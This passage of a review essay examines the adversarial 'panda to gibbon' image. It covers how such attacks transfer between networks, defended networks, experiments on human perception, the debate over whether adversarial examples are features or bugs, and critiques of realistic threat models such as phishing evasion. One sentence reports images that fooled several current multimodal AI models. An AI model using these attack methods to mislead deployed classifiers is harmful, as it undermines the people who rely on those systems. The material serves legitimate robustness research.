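| Primate | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Cat or other feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The 85.8% is less informative about pandas because canines account for 60% of the mammal cases, and ImageNet has so many dog breeds that networks easily mistake one for another. A rough correction from the published counts shows that, for mammals other than canines, between 65% and 88% of the wrong labels were also mammals. So labelling a panda as some other mammal is the usual kind of mistake.

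The study is indirect evidence about the panda figure, though, because it counts only images that fooled a network they were not made for, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet directly. One of the study's two attacks also allowed changes of up to 38 brightness levels out of 255, at least 20 times the panda's ε.

Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as a successful attack. Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, propose counting only mistakes that change the meaning. By that standard, an altered picture of a mug is adversarial if a classifier labels it "turnip", but not if it labels it "cup". The panda would probably still qualify, since "gibbon" means a different animal, but it is a milder case than Szegedy's ostriches. Pandas and gibbons are close among ImageNet's labels, which also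 include vehicles and furniture, so the figure alone doesn't show that a faint pattern can make a classifier give an image any label.

### A panda that became a guenon

In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) traced an altered panda photograph, different from the famous one, through the layers of ResNet-101, a 101-layer network. The network labelled it "guenon", a kind of African monkey. The attack was untargeted, so, as with "gibbon", nobody had chosen the wrong label in advance.

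Their program, AEVis, looks for the units in the network that are responsible for an answer. It chooses a set of units N that makes this sum as small as possible:

(p(x) − p(x; N))² + λ|N|²

Here p(x) is the network's output for picture x, and p(x; N) is its output when only the units in N contribute. The first term keeps the output close to the original, the second penalises large sets, and λ sets the balance between them. To make the search manageable, AEVis works layer by layer and selects whole feature maps, which are groups of units that respond to the same feature in different parts of the picture. The selected units and their connections form the picture's "datapath".

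An expert from the team that won a 2017 competition in attacking image classifiers used AEVis to compare 11 normal panda pictures with their altered versions, all labelled "guenon". The activity on the two datapaths was almost identical in the early layers, diverged sharply at one layer, and had about zero similarity by the last layers. The feature map with the largest difference at the layer where they diverged responds to black patches that look like a panda's ear. It responded to the normal picture but not to the altered one, and a later feature map for panda faces then also failed to respond to the altered picture.

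In an extended paper with the same title, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) traced the failure further back, to a feature map that responds to boundaries between black and white but had not responded to the outline of the ear. The expert reached the same feature map when starting from two later layers instead.

The loss of the ear explains why the answer was no longer "panda", and the same corner of the picture explains why it became a monkey. A dark strip there, with a lighter patch on each side, resembles a guenon's nose and cheeks. The strip is also in the normal photograph, where it did not trigger the feature map for monkey faces. In the altered version, a feature map for animal eyes responded to a small spot near the strip. The false eye and the "nose" were arranged like a face, and the monkey-face feature map responded to them.

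If this account is right, the label "guenon" depended on a strip of the photograph that happened to look like a monkey's nose. Something similar may have produced the label "gibbon", but nobody seems to have traced the original picture through GoogLeNet in this way.

The guenon story also calls for caution because it relies on one expert's interpretation of what each feature map detects. The case study did not test whether restoring the ear's outline brought "panda" back. Cao and colleagues also searched automatically for datapaths that leave the right class and join the wrong one. Their strict test required steady movement towards the wrong class through each of the last eight layers. When they compared altered pandas with the most similar picture from the wrong class, only about 6% passed. Either the test misses many real cases or most mistakes develop less neatly than the one in the case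 study.

### Other networks, other answers

The expert's colleague then gave the guenon picture to VGG-16, an older network that the attack had not been designed for. VGG-16 also got it wrong, but gave a different answer, "beagle", with only 46% confidence. According to Liu and colleagues, one cause was that a feature map for beagles' black noses responded to the panda's black ear.

Across all 1,000 altered pictures, the attack reduced ResNet-101's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.9% and VGG-16's from 84.8% to 22.4%, so it transferred well but not perfectly. This method won the competition, and it is a stronger attack than a single small FGSM step.

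Elsayed and colleagues write that the panda attack has "moderate but limited" ability to fool other models, or to work after geometric transformations such as rotation. They say this in a caption and give no error rates for the panda. The limited effect after transformations makes sense, because the method chooses +1 or −1 for each value according to the gradient at that exact position. Rotating or resizing the picture mixes neighbouring values, so many of the changes partly cancel.

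"Limited" can be reconciled with the original paper, which calls transfer across networks the most intriguing property of adversarial examples, because Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer on handwritten digits, with an ε of .25. They made adversarial digits on a maxout network and tested those that fooled it on two simpler models. They did not report testing the panda on a second network.

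| Second model | Gave the maxout network's wrong answer | Same, counting only digits that both got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

About 65% of these digits fooled the softmax classifier into any wrong answer, and about 29% fooled the RBF network, calculated by dividing the first percentage by the second for each model. Transfer was strongest between networks of the same design. In the group of twelve maxout networks, an attack calculated for only one member made the group as a whole mislabel 87.9% of the digits.

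"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes transfer to networks learning similar weights when trained on the same task, so a pattern aligned with one network's weights partly aligns with another's. This suggests that the panda should transfer less well, because its ε is far smaller and a partly aligned pattern may not change the scores enough to overturn the right answer. Szegedy's team had also found that transfer was weak at the smallest strengths.

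Networks are also less likely to agree on a wrong label for photographs than for digits. An ImageNet picture has 999 possible wrong labels, compared with nine for a digit. Ozbulak and colleagues note that even when attackers can make a second ImageNet network mislabel a picture, they rarely succeed in making it give the label they chose. Another network might well mislabel the panda, but there is little reason to expect it to answer "gibbon".

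Attackers can improve transfer by designing a perturbation against several networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks for their experiment on people. The panda's pattern was calculated from GoogLeNet alone.

### Networks trained to resist

GoogLeNet had no defence against such attacks, and ordinary networks remained vulnerable long after it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested several networks trained without adversarial training. Attacks with an ε of .01 reduced their accuracy to about zero. Under a weaker attack, a vision transformer, a newer type of network, labelled 48.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 6.1% for the compact network ShuffleNet.

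The usual measure for defended networks is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that keep their correct label under every change within ε. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that the measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the network on more pictures.

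The standard ε for ImageNet is now 4/255, or four brightness levels. The panda image used an ε of .007, which is 0.9 or 1.8 levels, depending on how GoogLeNet's inputs were scaled. The modern test therefore allows changes 2.2 or 4.5 times as large as the panda's, and its attacks take many steps instead of one.

In 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported a record robust accuracy of 38.61% at this ε. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, gave results for four strong defended networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The last column is calculated from the other two.

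| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that the attack overturns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |

An attacker with full access to the best of these networks, using a larger ε than the panda's, fails on nearly four out of five pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Readers who know only the panda figure would probably expect the attacker to succeed much more often.

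*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much the defence reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The 30 defended ImageNet networks it compares average 73.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under attack. The best ordinary network reaches 91.0% on unaltered pictures, but part of that gap exists because the defended networks use older or smaller designs. Compared with undefended networks of the same design, they lose 8.5 percentage points on average.

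Networks that resist small changes can still disagree with one another. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of their four defended networks gave different labels with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices only about half the time. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the two networks always disagree and so exactly one of them matches whichever label a person chooses. A fairer test used 17 other defended networks that were not used to make the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

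Nobody seems to have published a test of the original panda image on models from 2025 or 2026. Such a test would need the exact input values given to GoogLeNet, since a copy of the printed figure may not contain the perturbation. The figure and its caption are probably also in the training data of many current models, so an answer of "gibbon" could come from the caption rather than the perturbation. Researchers have made new images instead, and Zhang and colleagues found that theirs fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2.

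## Whether people are immune, and whether the pattern is noise

Readers can easily conclude from the panda figure that people see correctly where networks do not, and that the coloured pattern is meaningless. François Chollet drew the first conclusion when he cited the panda as evidence of a deep difference between networks and human perception.

The figure is a poor test of human vision. If Goodfellow's account of the image file is right, the two printed photographs are identical, so there is no change for a reader to notice. Even if they differ slightly, Goodfellow's team designed the pattern to fool GoogLeNet, not people.

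### What counts as a mistake

Elsayed and colleagues call the panda a "canonical" adversarial example. They also correct two common misunderstandings of the term, either of which would mean that, by definition, no adversarial example could fool a person.

If the change must be imperceptible, it could never make a person see a dog instead of a cat, because that would change what the person perceives.

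An adversarial example has to fool the model, but it can fool people too, so the two don't have to disagree. A person in a hurry may well misjudge whether a number is prime, for example, even though the question has a correct answer. The correct label for an altered photograph is harder to define, because the picture no longer shows a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people gave the original photograph, and assume that a small perturbation doesn't change it. The correct label therefore still depends on people's judgement, but of the original photograph, not the altered one.

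The panda figure encourages the second misunderstanding as well as the first, because readers know that "gibbon" is wrong by looking at the panda.

### Cats, dogs and 63 milliseconds

An attacker cannot compute gradients for a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, hoping that it would affect people too. They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture, as the human eye does. They set ε at 32 brightness levels out of 255, large enough for people to see that something had been added. This is 18 to 36 times the panda's ε, depending on how GoogLeNet's inputs were scaled.

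The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of black-and-white patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". At this speed people make mistakes even on ordinary photographs, so a small effect is easier to detect. The experiment had four conditions:

- an unaltered photograph, for instance of a cat
- the same cat with a perturbation that makes networks answer "dog"
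- the cat with that perturbation turned upside down
- a forced error, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", where the participant still had to choose between "cat" and "dog"

The upside-down pattern controls for picture quality because it has the same specks at the same strengths, but they no longer line up with the photograph. It changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the attacks fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

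The table counts the people who were less accurate with the adversarial pattern than in each of the two comparison conditions.

| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered photographs | Less accurate than with the flipped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Across the three groups, the adversarial pattern did more harm than the flipped one in 61 of 91 cases, compared with about 45 expected if its orientation made no difference. The effect on each person was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) and estimated that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial pattern than with the flipped one. The same pictures always fooled all ten networks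 used to design them.

One objection is that the pattern may just hide the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, and that the flipped version would hide them less well. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, as people still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9% of the flipped ones.

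The forced-error condition answers much of this objection. Covering up parts of an aeroplane would not give people a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". In all three image groups, more than half the time, people chose the label that the perturbation favoured, most often with spiders and snakes. The bias was clear only in quick answers.

People with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's many feedback connections, which these networks lack, may make people more resistant when they have time. Their other explanation is that people may remain vulnerable to perturbations designed for a system with feedback, which attacks on these networks cannot find. So the experiment leaves open whether an unhurried person is immune to every small perturbation or only to those made using networks like these.

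### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers, with no time limit. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network labels as familiar objects. For example, AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel". Other pictures were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures.

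Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people, and reported that 81% to 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages don't show how often each person agreed, and calculated average agreement from the same data.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
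|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
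| Photographs with a patch of noise, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the tests with 48 labels. Random guessing there would produce an average of one match in 48 pictures, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. By that measure, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in these two tests matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

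Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. A network had labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is easy to guess if none of the alternatives are orange or curved. The researchers therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Over ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had chosen its answer from 1,000 labels with over 99% confidence. The researchers also generated new static-like images that two networks labelled confidently, and people matched those labels no better than chance.

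This is convincing evidence against a general human ability to read adversarial images. The weaker claim that some of these pictures contain visible hints of the label a network gives them still stands. The 2019 journal version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* is already more cautious than the manuscript, and concedes that there may be other reasons to doubt that people and machines are alike.

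Neither team tested the panda, although Dujmović and colleagues reprinted it. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even when forced to choose. They thought this failure might have little to do with how people recognise objects, because eyes and screens cannot resolve such a faint change. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, since some attacks visibly change an object's colour or pose. That is a good reply for those attacks, but it doesn't apply to the panda.

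### Fainter changes and no time limit

Goodfellow and Shlens, two of the panda paper's three authors, worked on the 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues, which used much fainter perturbations than the 2018 experiment. The study set ε at 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, the smallest of which is only 1.1 to 2.2 times the panda's. People saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and could look for as long as they wanted.

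In one experiment, participants compared two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, both copies might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat. Since both copies show the same omelette, any consistent preference must come from the perturbations.

With ε at 2, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 389 participants the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The bias grew with ε. A neural network that was not used to make the pictures chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time at the faintest setting.

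The omelette question is odd, and people may have interpreted it in different ways. Two companion experiments avoid this problem but have problems of their own. When people compared a cat made more cat-like with a cat made less so, the perturbation might have sharpened one picture and blurred the other. When they compared a perturbation with its mirror image, one copy might have looked more distorted. All three experiments found a bias in the predicted direction, and none of these flaws alone explains all three results.

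When participants in the study had to name the object in a single picture, they made relatively few errors, even with ε at 16. So people do see correctly where networks fail, as the panda figure suggests, but changes this faint still have some effect on their vision.

The panda's pattern would probably affect people less than the 2018 and 2023 perturbations did. It came from one network, GoogLeNet, while they came from groups of networks. In a preliminary example, Elsayed and colleagues found that an altered cat looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks. GoogLeNet is also a convolutional network, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that people were less convinced by perturbations from a convolutional network than by those from a self-attention network, a newer type that relies more on shapes. The self-attention perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects.

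### Training on wrong labels

The panda's pattern is not noise in the sense of random changes, since random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. "Noise" can also mean a pattern that carries no real information about what a photograph shows. A carefully calculated pattern could still be noise in this sense if it exploited only accidental flaws in one network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that perturbations often do contain such information.

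By a feature they mean any quantity f(x) that one can calculate from a picture x, such as how furry it looks. Take two kinds of picture, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all pictures. The feature is robust if it stays useful even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each picture:

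E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Suppose a faint texture is slightly more common in photographs of gibbons than of pandas. Training a network only for accuracy rewards it for using the texture, even if people never notice it. An attacker can add the texture to a photograph of a panda without changing anything a person would see.

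To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took a training photograph, for example of a cat, and chose a wrong label, such as "deer". They changed the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a deer, then stored it with that label. To a person, it still looked like a cat. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network only on these mislabeled pictures, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

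| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest accuracies but is the most informative. In that version, every cat gets the label "deer", every deer gets "dog", and so on through the categories. A network that learned from the visible animals would label a normal cat "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The new network labelled 43.7% of normal, unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing on CIFAR-10. It must have learned a good deal from the perturbations that also applied to normal photographs, which would not happen if the perturbations were meaningless.

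This could also explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the perturbed pictures. The designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Features and bugs

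Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations teach a network nothing of the kind. He attacked one network, f, while keeping ten others of the same design, fᵢ, on the correct label. At each step he moved the picture so as to reduce

L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

where L is a network's error for the given label. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

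Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with a fixed wrong label. A network trained on his special perturbations got 2.5% of normal photographs right, and one trained on standard perturbations got 23.7%, well below the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. He had limited the change to each pixel value separately, as in the panda image, and under that limit the network learned more from the visible animals than from the perturbations.

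Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that other causes were possible. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), their reply to critics, lists "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. It also points out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, which fits their view that transfer comes from shared features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, draws a broader conclusion, calling it "unavoidable" that the features behind adversarial examples are more than quirks of a training set. Nakkiran's result rules this out, because it shows that some are only quirks of one network.

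*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) questioned whether the experiment needed perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs classified 49.7% of normal photographs correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the network that produced them. For example, if the network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, its answer shows that it associates green with frogs.

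Engstrom and colleagues reply that passing on useful features in this way is what they had proposed. Their better argument uses Nakkiran's pictures, which also have labels that match a trained network's answers, yet a new network learns almost nothing useful from them. Matching labels are therefore not enough for a new network to learn something useful, and the content of the perturbation matters.

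A third critic, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the half of the experiment that used random wrong labels. There, a perturbation towards "deer" can add a trace of ordinary, visible deer features. Goh trained a simple linear model on robust features alone, and it reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, well above guessing, but only 6.81% with the fixed labels, below guessing. So the 63.3% result partly reflects features that people could recognise, but Goh found no sign of this in the 43.7% result.

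Researchers have recently focused on measuring what share of attacks alter features that different networks learn in common, and what share exploit flaws in a single network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how much an adversarial picture changed the copies' answers. A large change suggests that the perturbation altered features that all the copies had learned. If the answers hardly change, the perturbation exploits a flaw in the original network. At small ε, a sizeable share of successful attacks exploited such flaws, while at larger ε most attacks altered shared features.

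Ilyas and colleagues had also tried to remove non-robust features from the training pictures, and found that ordinary training on the cleaned set produced a more robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network was only 2.0% accurate under an attack with an ε of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the cleaned pictures still contain non-robust features.

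*Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs, and identifies test photographs on which robust networks do better. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical scans. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition inside the network, the overlap that occurs when a network represents more features than it has room to keep separate.

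### The panda's own pattern

None of these training experiments used FGSM, the one-step, untargeted method of Goodfellow and colleagues; Ilyas and colleagues took many steps towards a chosen label. A single step away from "panda" can contain features of other animals, since it favours labels that were already likely. Nakkiran expects an ordinary gradient to mix such features with changes that mean nothing outside the network. FGSM then changes every pixel value by the same amount, however little it affects the result.

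The faintness of the pattern does not rule out real features. The total change in the CIFAR-10 experiment, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, comes to about .009 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. The panda's change was .0035 or .007 on the same scale. People cannot make sense of non-robust features, so their finding no meaningful structure in the magnified pattern does not rule out real features either.

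The pattern's small ε also suggests that it mostly exploited quirks of GoogLeNet, given what Crawford and colleagues found about weak attacks, although they used much smaller pictures and a different attack. So does Zhou and Firestone's observation that a small rotation or rescaling usually restores the original label of images like the panda. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial pictures, 95.1% of the standard ones kept the attacker's label, compared with 3.9% of those designed not to transfer, 85.7% of which went back to the correct label.

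A direct test would be to apply the panda's one-step attack to a large set of photographs at the same ε, label each altered photograph with GoogLeNet's wrong answer, and train a new network on the results. If that network could then recognise gibbons in unaltered photographs, the pattern would probably contain some features of gibbons.

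## Whether an attacker needs a change that nobody can see

The change to the panda is too small for people to notice, and many researchers thought this was part of what made such attacks dangerous. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that people couldn't notice, and found no compelling example.

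They were criticising papers that proposed defences against small perturbations. In well over fifty of these, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change it only within a limit such as ε, and wins if the model gives a wrong answer. Many of the papers said that such defences would make real systems more secure.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they are free to submit to the model.

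| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given picture, changed so that nobody can tell | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Someone banned from a building walks past guards and a face recognition camera |
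| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or function | A spammer sends an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The panda belongs in the first row. In the other rows, the attacker can make changes that people would notice. People watching a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed, so they put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so nobody has an original to compare it with. Comiter's grid for the Belfer Center sorts attacks by whether people can see the change, but not by whether the attacker would mind if they did.

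Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible change often helps the attacker, who can then deny having done anything or go on for longer before someone notices. But an attacker whose invisible change fails can try a stronger one or start from a different picture. A defence that works only against invisible changes would not stop this attacker.

### Hiding a number plate

One proposed attack does seem to require a subtle change. A driver adds a pattern to a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it, but a police officer who stops the car for another reason sees an ordinary plate.

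Gilmer and colleagues note that people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can challenge it. The reviewer will read the correct number, because the pattern fools only the software. The driver would do better to cover the plate with something that looks like mud, which also stops the reviewer from reading the number and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

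"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" also argues that knocking a stop sign over is easier than designing stickers for it, and works from every angle and in any light. Wind knocks signs over too, so the designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

The crudest method on their list is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made this easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary pictures. If a defence raises that rate from 5% to 10%, the attacker needs about 10 tries on average instead of 20.

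They also tested the best defence for handwritten digits at the time, a network trained to withstand an ε of .3. The training did not protect it against obvious changes that wouldn't confuse a person. When they changed only the background, leaving every digit readable to people, the network got all of them wrong. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries.

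This result is strong evidence that resistance to small changes does not amount to general security, although digits on a plain background are an unusually easy target for this attack. The evidence that no attacker needs an invisible change is weaker. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and say that a realistic case where an attacker does need one could still turn up.

### Why so many researchers chose this problem

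*An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), an essay on their paper, prints the panda image and calls it "The image that started it all." It compares researchers to people looking for a key under a streetlight, who have shown very thoroughly that the key is not in the lit area when it is lying just outside.

A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that researchers like the problem because they can define it in one short equation without knowing a particular industry. It also suggests that people enjoy reading about these attacks because the mistakes are funny and make humans look superior. This is speculation, but the panda image fits it well. Gilmer and colleagues also thought that a measurable goal had encouraged follow-up papers.

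In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) reprinted the panda and argued that the limit on the perturbation had misled the field. Borji wrote that even a visible change can go unreported, because nobody checks the inputs of a system that processes millions of pictures. The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no visible difference, but can change many of its values by far more than the limit allows.

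Borji would count any altered picture x′ as an adversarial example if

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

Here g gives the correct label and f gives the model's answer. The change can be a rotation, a blur or a visible pattern, as long as the correct label stays the same.

This definition is closer to what a real attacker can do, but it makes testing harder because someone has to check that each altered picture still deserves its original label. Borji also argues that the limit has led researchers to patch existing networks when they should be looking for new kinds that rely more on shape, as people do. The essay, which Borji presents as a personal view, includes no experiment showing that such networks would solve the problem.

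### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. Their team included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton. They first searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, where "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

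They then examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector that uses several image classifiers checked hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and was unsure about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

The tricks on those 100 pages were simple, and some pages used more than one. The attackers altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures.

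Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain that none of the pages came from a gradient-based attack. They also looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. If a phishing page had fooled the detector as thoroughly as the panda image fooled GoogLeNet, which was 99.3% confident in "gibbon", it would have passed as safe and never reached the researchers. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and often work, but it can't show how rare sophisticated attacks are.

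It also describes how Facebook deals with spam. The company looks for signs of automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then uses a classifier to examine the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, whereas the attacker in the white-box panda example has full access to the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% included tests on images and only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems.

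Later work supports parts of this criticism. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the threats studied in research apply to industry, but that researchers often assume attackers know more than they do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited no concrete evidence that a real attacker had used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector.

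### When the answer should change and doesn't

The panda figure shows a network changing its answer when it should have kept it. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use the term "excessive invariance" for the opposite error, in which a network keeps its answer when it should change it.

An extreme case is a program that labels every picture "panda". No perturbation could make it answer "gibbon", so it would resist the panda attack perfectly, but it would also label a photograph of a gibbon "panda".

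Jacobsen and colleagues looked for this failure in networks that read handwritten digits. They altered each digit towards a similar-looking one, such as an 8 towards a 3, and asked 40 people what they saw. In one set, they changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels, and could change those completely. In the other, they could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3. People read a different digit in 55% of the first set and 21% of the second.

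The researchers then gave the networks the pictures that people now read differently. A network that had followed the change would give the same new answer as people.

| Network | Agreed with people, few pixels changed | Agreed with people, every pixel changed by up to .3 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54% | 0% |
| Designed to resist changes to a few pixels | 38% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel | 56% | 0% |
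| Adversarially trained, limit on the total change | 27% | 5% |

The first two rows support the claim that defending a network can make this failure worse. The third does not, since that network did slightly better than the undefended one. The last column shows a failure that nearly all the networks shared, including the undefended one, so it is weak evidence of the defences' effects.

The follow-up study *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found that defences against small perturbations reduce accuracy on pictures altered so that their correct label changes. Some of the tested networks came with a mathematical proof that no change within a certain limit could alter their answer. But some changes within that limit made people see a different digit or object. The proof still held for these pictures,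 so it guaranteed that the network would give the original label, which was now wrong.

A single number for the size of a change cannot separate changes that matter from changes that don't. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a photograph containing a tennis ball and a strawberry. By a common measure, removing the ball changes the picture by 23.2, while adding an almost invisible pattern across the whole picture changes it by 24.3. A network trained to ignore every change up to 24.3 would have to keep answering "tennis ball" after the ball was removed.

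The limit in the panda example is too small to cause this conflict, because changing each pixel value by .007 cannot turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon. The conflict appears when researchers raise the limit, ε, to cover visible changes, so a larger ε would not resolve the critics' objection.

### The case for keeping the test

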